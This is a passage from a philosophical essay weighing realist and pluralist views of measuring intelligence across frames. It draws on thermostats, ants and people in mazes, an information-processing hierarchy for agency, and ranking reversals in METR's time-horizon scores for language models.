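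But realists can still hope to find rules for converting scores from one frame to another, as physicists can for speeds measured from different trains. Realism also does not require every pair of systems to have a fixed order. Oldenburg and colleagues note that a realist can accept that different systems are best under different resource limits, so the steady agent and the explorer do not by themselves count against realism.

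Comparisons of intelligence can still be meaningful even though their results depend on the frame. The ants and the people moved loads of the same shape through the same maze, and comparing them gives a clear result once we fix the group size and the rules about talking. Pluralism has another problem, which Oldenburg and colleagues also raise. If any way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent, and we can no longer use the word to distinguish between them.

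Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) worry that frames make agency a property of someone's perspective instead of the system. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, they propose classifying systems by how they process information internally. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but fixed rules, and Class III systems change their own rules in response to their activity. Only Class III systems can be agents, but being in Class III is not enough.

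Their treatment of thermostats suggests that looking inside does not avoid the problem. They put "classical on/off thermostats" in Class I and "bang-bang thermostats" in Class II, but engineers use both names for controllers that switch fully on or fully off. One difference could be memory. A thermostat that turns on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has to store whether it is already heating, because at 20 degrees it could be either on or off. Whether this memory belongs to the thermostat or to the boiler's valve depends on where we draw the boundary.

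They also overlook that a result can depend on a frame without being a matter of opinion, as with the game-playing programs. For example, the thermostat Patient does better than Quick with the slow boiler, regardless of anyone's opinion of either.

Ranking reversals provide a more precise test of realism. If each agent had one number for its intelligence, and a higher number always meant a higher score in any given frame, rankings would reverse only through chance or measurement error. A genuine reversal between tests of the same ability therefore shows that one number per agent is not enough.

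METR's curve has only two parameters for each language model, its 50% time horizon and its slope. These are enough to produce the reversal between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the reversal doesn't show that we need a separate number for every frame. The two parameters also predict, at least roughly, how each model will do on tasks of untested lengths. If a few numbers could predict scores across many boundaries and budgets, realists would keep most of what they want, though not a single ranking. Pluralists would be right if every new frame required a new number. Testing this across ants, people and language models would be difficult because so few tasks suit all three.
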